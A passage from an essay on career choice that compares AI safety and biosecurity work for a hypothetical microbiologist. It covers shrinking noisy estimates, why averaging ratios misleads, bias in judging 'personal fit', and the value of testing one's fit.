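Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before making it. The noisier the estimate, the less weight it gets. That weight, called reliability here, is:

reliability = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

Reliability is 0.8 if the errors are half as spread out as the true values, and 0.2 if they are twice as spread out.

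Relative fit and the cause gap are both ratios, so it makes sense to shrink their logarithms. Suppose a person would have expected both ratios to be 1 before looking at any evidence. Multiplying the logarithm of an estimate by its reliability is then the same as raising the estimate to that power:

adjusted ratio = estimate ^ reliability

The table applies this to a cause gap of 10 and a relative fit of 5. The reliabilities are illustrative.

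| Reliability of the gap | Reliability of fit | Adjusted gap | Adjusted fit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 | AI safety |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | Biosecurity |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 1.6 | AI safety |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | AI safety |

Uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for biosecurity only if the person's estimate of her fit is more reliable than her estimate of the gap. With the values used here, the estimate of fit has to be more than 1.4 times as reliable.

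A reliability of 0.3 for the gap means that errors are about 1.5 times as spread out as the true gaps. This is believable, because just changing the definition of biosecurity moved G from about 1 to over 100.

A reliability of 0.6 for fit is optimistic. Reliability is the square of the correlation between the estimates and the truth, so 0.6 requires a correlation of 0.77. Good selection methods have correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, so their reliability is at most 0.25, which would shrink a relative fit of 5 to 1.5. A long track record with a correlation of 0.7 would shrink it only to 2.2, just above the adjusted gap of 2.0. The argument from uncertainty therefore works for some established specialists, but not for a student who feels she would be good at biology.

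The model of predicted output already multiplies by the predictor's correlation with output, so a fit calculated that way needs no further shrinking. titotal makes a similar point about the charity evaluator GiveWell, which already multiplies the measured benefits of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence for them comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment.

The starting point can matter as much as the reliability. Someone who expected a gap of 3 before seeing the estimate of 10 should end up at 4.3 instead of 2.0, and choose AI safety. An established virologist likewise has reason to start with a relative fit above 1. If he starts at 3, his estimate of 5 shrinks only to 4.1.

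One commenter on lukeprog's post objected that the correction just replaces one set of estimates with another. That is partly right, because nobody observes the true gaps between causes or can measure their spread. titotal accepts that correcting for the curse adds new sources of error and could make things worse. Errors that two estimates share reduce the curse. A forecaster who is too gloomy about technology in general may overstate the risks from AI and from pathogens by the same factor, which would leave her ratio of the two correct.

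Very large estimates may need more shrinking than the formula gives them. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argue that the best results need not come from the most able people when extreme results are less reliable. Similarly, the largest estimated gaps between causes could turn out not to be the largest true gaps. At a reliability of 0.3, an estimated gap of 1,000 shrinks to 8. But if that estimate came from multiplying several speculative guesses, its reliability might be only 0.1, and it would shrink to 2, the same as an estimated gap of 10 at a reliability of 0.3.

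### Why averaging ratios misleads

Someone who is unsure about G can get the wrong answer by averaging several possible values. Suppose a year of AI safety work is equally likely to be worth 100 units or 1 unit, and a year of biosecurity work is certainly worth 10.

| | AI work is worth 100 | AI work is worth 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 1 | 50.5 |
| Biosecurity | 10 | 10 | 10 |
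| Biosecurity ÷ AI safety | 0.1 | 10 | 5.05 |

AI safety has about five times the expected value of biosecurity. But the average ratio of biosecurity's value to AI safety's is also about five, which seems to make biosecurity five times as good.

The expected values are the right guide because wrongly choosing biosecurity would lose 90 units if AI work is worth 100, while wrongly choosing AI safety would lose only 9 if AI work is worth 1. The average ratio doesn't reflect this difference because it measures biosecurity in units of AI work, which are worth very little in the case where biosecurity looks best.

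The same mistake produces the two-envelope paradox. One envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you are holding one of them. The other is equally likely to contain twice as much as yours or half as much, so on average it seems to contain 1.25 times as much, and you should apparently switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back. *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans, 2025) shows that choosing by the average ratio is invalid, and that the relevant quantity is the ratio of the expected values. Averaging ratios is safe if the denominator has the same expected value in every case, as biosecurity does in the table.

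Knowing the possible ratios is therefore not enough to tell which cause is better in expectation. In the table, AI work is either ten times as good as biosecurity or a tenth as good. If AI work were certainly worth 10 and biosecurity were worth either 1 or 100, the possible ratios would be the same, but biosecurity would be five times better in expectation. Shiller (2024) calls this the ratio incorporation problem in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*. What a ratio implies depends on which of the two values someone would revise on learning it.

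The error can be large with realistic numbers. If AI risk is 25%, the middle of Ajeya Cotra's range, and biological risk is equally likely to be 3% or 0.1%, the average of the two ratios is 129, while dividing 25% by the average biological risk gives 16. A person who takes sceptics about biological risk seriously could therefore get a ratio eight times too high by averaging the ratios instead of the risks.

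Estimates of relative fit can be wrong in the same way, usually in favour of the cause a person already knows. Suppose the microbiologist is confident of a fit of 3 in biosecurity, but her fit in AI safety is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1.25. Her relative fit would then be 12 or 2.4, which averages 7.2. But her average fit in AI safety is 0.75, so her correct break-even point is 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4.

The shrinkage calculation needs the same care, because its starting point of 1 has to be a ratio of expected values. Suppose someone initially thinks AI work is equally likely to be better or worse than biosecurity work, with about a two-thirds chance that the two are within a factor of 3 of each other. If all that uncertainty is about AI work, its expected value is already about 1.8 times that of biosecurity work. With a starting point of 1.8, the estimate of 10 shrinks to 3.0 instead of 2.0, so it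 exceeds the adjusted fit of 2.6.

### Work that might do harm, and work that helps twice

Ratios are useless when one of the values might be zero or negative. A commenter on the forum post *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* points out that a project whose expected effect is harmful can still have a good average ratio of effect to cost. Anyone calculating a ratio therefore has to include the possibility of harm in the expected value first.

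Suppose G would be 10 if all AI safety work helped, but there is a probability q that a given job does as much harm as it would otherwise do good. The expected gap is then:

G = 10 × (1 − 2q)

At q = 20% the gap falls to 6, and at 30% to 4, which is the microbiologist's break-even point. At 50% an AI safety job does no good on average, and nobody should take one however well it suits them. Doubt about whether AI safety work helps therefore favours biosecurity, but biosecurity research can also backfire, and if q is the same in both causes, it cancels out. Anyone who estimated tractability from the field's net results has already counted the harmful projects and should not subtract them again.

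Estimating q for each job would be better still. The chance of harm may be much higher in a job improving AI capabilities than in one drafting reporting rules, so an average over the whole field could overstate the chance for the second.

G is also lower if the biosecurity work limits harm from AI. At the midpoints of Cotra's estimates, G falls by a factor of up to 2.25 if a tenth of the AI risk depends on bioweapons. This reduction applies to the microbiologist's early-warning system, which would detect a new pathogen whether a person or an AI had designed it, but would not apply to a programme that only screens the staff of biology laboratories.

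AI safety work can also reduce biological risk, for example by stopping AI systems from helping people design pathogens. But even if half of Cotra's 2% biological risk depended on such help, AI safety work would address 26 percentage points of risk instead of 25, which barely changes the ratio. The overlap therefore strengthens the case for biosecurity much more than the case for AI safety.

A 20% chance of harm alone would reduce G from 10 to 6, and the overlap alone would reduce it to 4.4. In either case, the microbiologist should still choose AI safety. Together, they reduce G to 2.7, and she should choose biosecurity. Several modest corrections in the same direction can reverse a choice that none of them would reverse alone, so she should also look for corrections in the opposite direction, such as Eli Lifland's point that AI work could improve the future even if humanity survives anyway.

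### Calling an existing interest "personal fit"

Shrinking an estimate corrects for random error but not for wishful thinking. *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* (Joris, 2024) describes an event for people new to effective altruism, where many used "personal fit" to justify working on a problem they already cared about, such as climate change or gender equality. Because they had studied the problem and felt motivated to work on it, they concluded that their fit was excellent and that working on it must be the best thing they could do.

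Joris thinks many of them overrated their fit, underrated the differences between causes, or were more committed to one cause than to doing the most good. He recommends finding high-impact options first and then asking which of them fit. Mjreard, a commenter, sees a more general pattern in which people look for a vague variable that they can claim to know better than anyone else, then set it as high as they need. Fit is ideal for this because few others can contradict a person about what she is good at.

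Biases that would not look outrageous on their own can also multiply into a large error. Suppose the microbiologist puts her relative fit at 4 and the gap at 3, and chooses biosecurity. If she has overrated her fit in biosecurity by half, underrated her fit in AI safety by a third, and put the gap at half its true size, her relative fit is actually about 1.8 and the gap is 6. She would then do over three times as much good in AI safety.

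Greg Lewis, the doctor who moved into biosecurity, describes a warning sign he calls suspicious convergence. In his example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. The best option by one standard is seldom the best by another, even if the two standards tend to agree, because many other options are nearly as good by the first standard and one of them will probably do better by the second. Oliver's claim is therefore more likely to be explained by bias than by the opera happening to be best for both.

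One of Lewis's examples was that people often join the effective altruism movement, keep the job they already had, and then find new reasons why it is best. He was still in medicine himself and admitted that his decision to stay was probably not based on the merits.

The warning is weaker for the microbiologist than for Oliver. Lewis notes that convergence is less surprising when there are few options, and the microbiologist has only two. Even if her interests had nothing to do with where she could do most good, they would point to the right job half the time. Her years in the laboratory also gave her the interest and the skill, so the two should often favor the same job. It would be much more suspicious if a climate campaigner learned about existential risk, compared a dozen causes, and found that climate change still came first.

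Lewis also says that showing someone to be biased does not refute their argument, so Eleanor should still check whether Oliver is right about the opera. The microbiologist can test herself for bias by writing down the smallest cause gap that would make her leave biosecurity, then seeing whether that number rises whenever she reads a higher estimate of G. If it does, she is probably defending a decision she has already made.

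### Motivation, roots and deference

The best reply to Joris is that an existing interest is part of fit. Amber Dawn, another commenter on his post, argues that motivation and a history with an issue matter a great deal, especially when so many people apply for the usual jobs in effective altruism. Someone who moves into AI safety without much enthusiasm has to compete with people who already know the field and find it easier to work hard. Another commenter, David T, adds that people generally perform better for longer at things they like.

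Motivation may matter most through its effect on persistence. Suppose the microbiologist would stay in biosecurity for ten years but would quit AI research out of boredom after four and do nothing useful afterwards. That difference alone would multiply her relative fit for biosecurity by 2.5. If enjoying a subject only made her work 10% harder, the effect would hardly matter. She should count motivation only through its effect on her output, because adding it as a separate reason would count it twice.

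Arden, of 80,000 Hours, agreed that motivation raises fit but thought people were far too quick to conclude that they fit one cause better than the others. Every problem has many kinds of jobs, and motivation is only one influence on how well someone does them. 80,000 Hours likewise says that gut-level motivation does not reliably predict success, although a lack of excitement should make a person hesitate.

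David T also warns against the opposite mistake, deferring too much to a ranking of causes. In his example, a graduate with good quantitative skills might do about the same work at GiveWell as anyone else it could have hired, but might radically improve a charity that works on gender equality, a lower-ranked cause. Another commenter, Lorenzo Buonanno, sees people make mistakes in both directions. He also notes that few people make Joris's criticism of researchers who chose to study the inner workings of AI systems because they already liked the subject. A programmer who decides that AI safety is the most important cause has reached as convenient a conclusion as the biologist did.

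Advisers' views are also weaker evidence than they seem when the advisers rely on one another. A reader who consults both Cotra and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, her main source on biology, gets only about one independent estimate of the biological risk. The same is true of ten friends who have all read the 80,000 Hours ranking. A person who doesn't understand the reasons behind a ranking should still give it some weight, but only as a single noisy estimate of G, and should leave judgements about her own fit to people who have seen her work.

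### What testing can settle

A person can find out more about her fit by trying the work. 80,000 Hours recommends a series of tests, starting with those that take the least time. The last column assumes a working life of ten years at about 2,000 hours a year.

| Test | Time | Share of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Read career reviews and search online | 1–2 hours | 0.01% |
| Talk to someone in the field | 2 hours | 0.01% |
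| Talk to three more people and read a book or two | 20 hours | 0.1% |
| Apply for jobs, volunteer or do a short project | 1–4 weeks | 0.2–0.8% |
| Take a work placement, internship or course of study | 2–24 months | 2–20% |

A test is useful only if some result would change the choice. The microbiologist's fit in AI safety is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1.25, and her fit in biosecurity is 3. If G is below 2.4, she should choose biosecurity even if the test goes well, and if G is above 12, she should choose AI safety even if it goes badly. The next table shows the good she can expect to do, measured in average biosecurity workers, with and without a perfect test of her fit in AI safety.

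| Cause gap | Without a test | With a perfect test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | none |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 33% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 17% |
| 10 | 7.5 | 7.75 | 3% |
| 15 | 11.25 | 11.25 | none |

Testing is most valuable at a gap of 4, where she would otherwise be indifferent. Even a year-long placement would then be worth a tenth of her career. At a gap of 10, a four-week project would pay for itself, but a six-month placement would cost more than she could expect to gain. With only three years of useful work left, the year-long placement would cost a third of her time and would not be worth it even at a gap of 4. (All these figures are illustrative, and they assume that she does nothing useful during the test and that both offers stay open.)

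Real tests are less accurate. If a short project were right 80% of the time, the gain at a gap of 4 would fall from 33% to 20%. At a gap of 10, the gain would disappear, because she should go into AI safety even after a bad result.

The project should resemble the job. Reading about AI safety would show the microbiologist whether the subject interests her, but a month spent repeating a published experiment would show whether she can do the research. A beginner's results will probably be poor whatever her potential, so 80,000 Hours suggests looking at how fast someone is improving. It also suggests asking people who have hired for that kind of job and are likely to be honest, without relying too much on any one opinion. A trial job of a couple of months is especially informative because the employer will also try to assess her fit quickly.

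She would learn much less about the cause gap by trying the work. After a month of AI research, she may know whether she is any good at it, but she will know hardly any more about the probability of an AI catastrophe. If her choice depends mainly on whether G is 2 or 20, she should spend the time studying the arguments about risk, tractability and neglectedness, and talking to people who disagree about them.

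80,000 Hours advises people to stop comparing paths once their best guess no longer changes. They should then take a job for a few years, which is a longer experiment. Before starting a trial in AI safety, the microbiologist should write down which results would make her take the AI job and show the list to someone who has no stake in her decision. Otherwise she could read a mediocre month as proof that she belongs in biosecurity or as a slow start in AI safety, depending on which field she already preferred.
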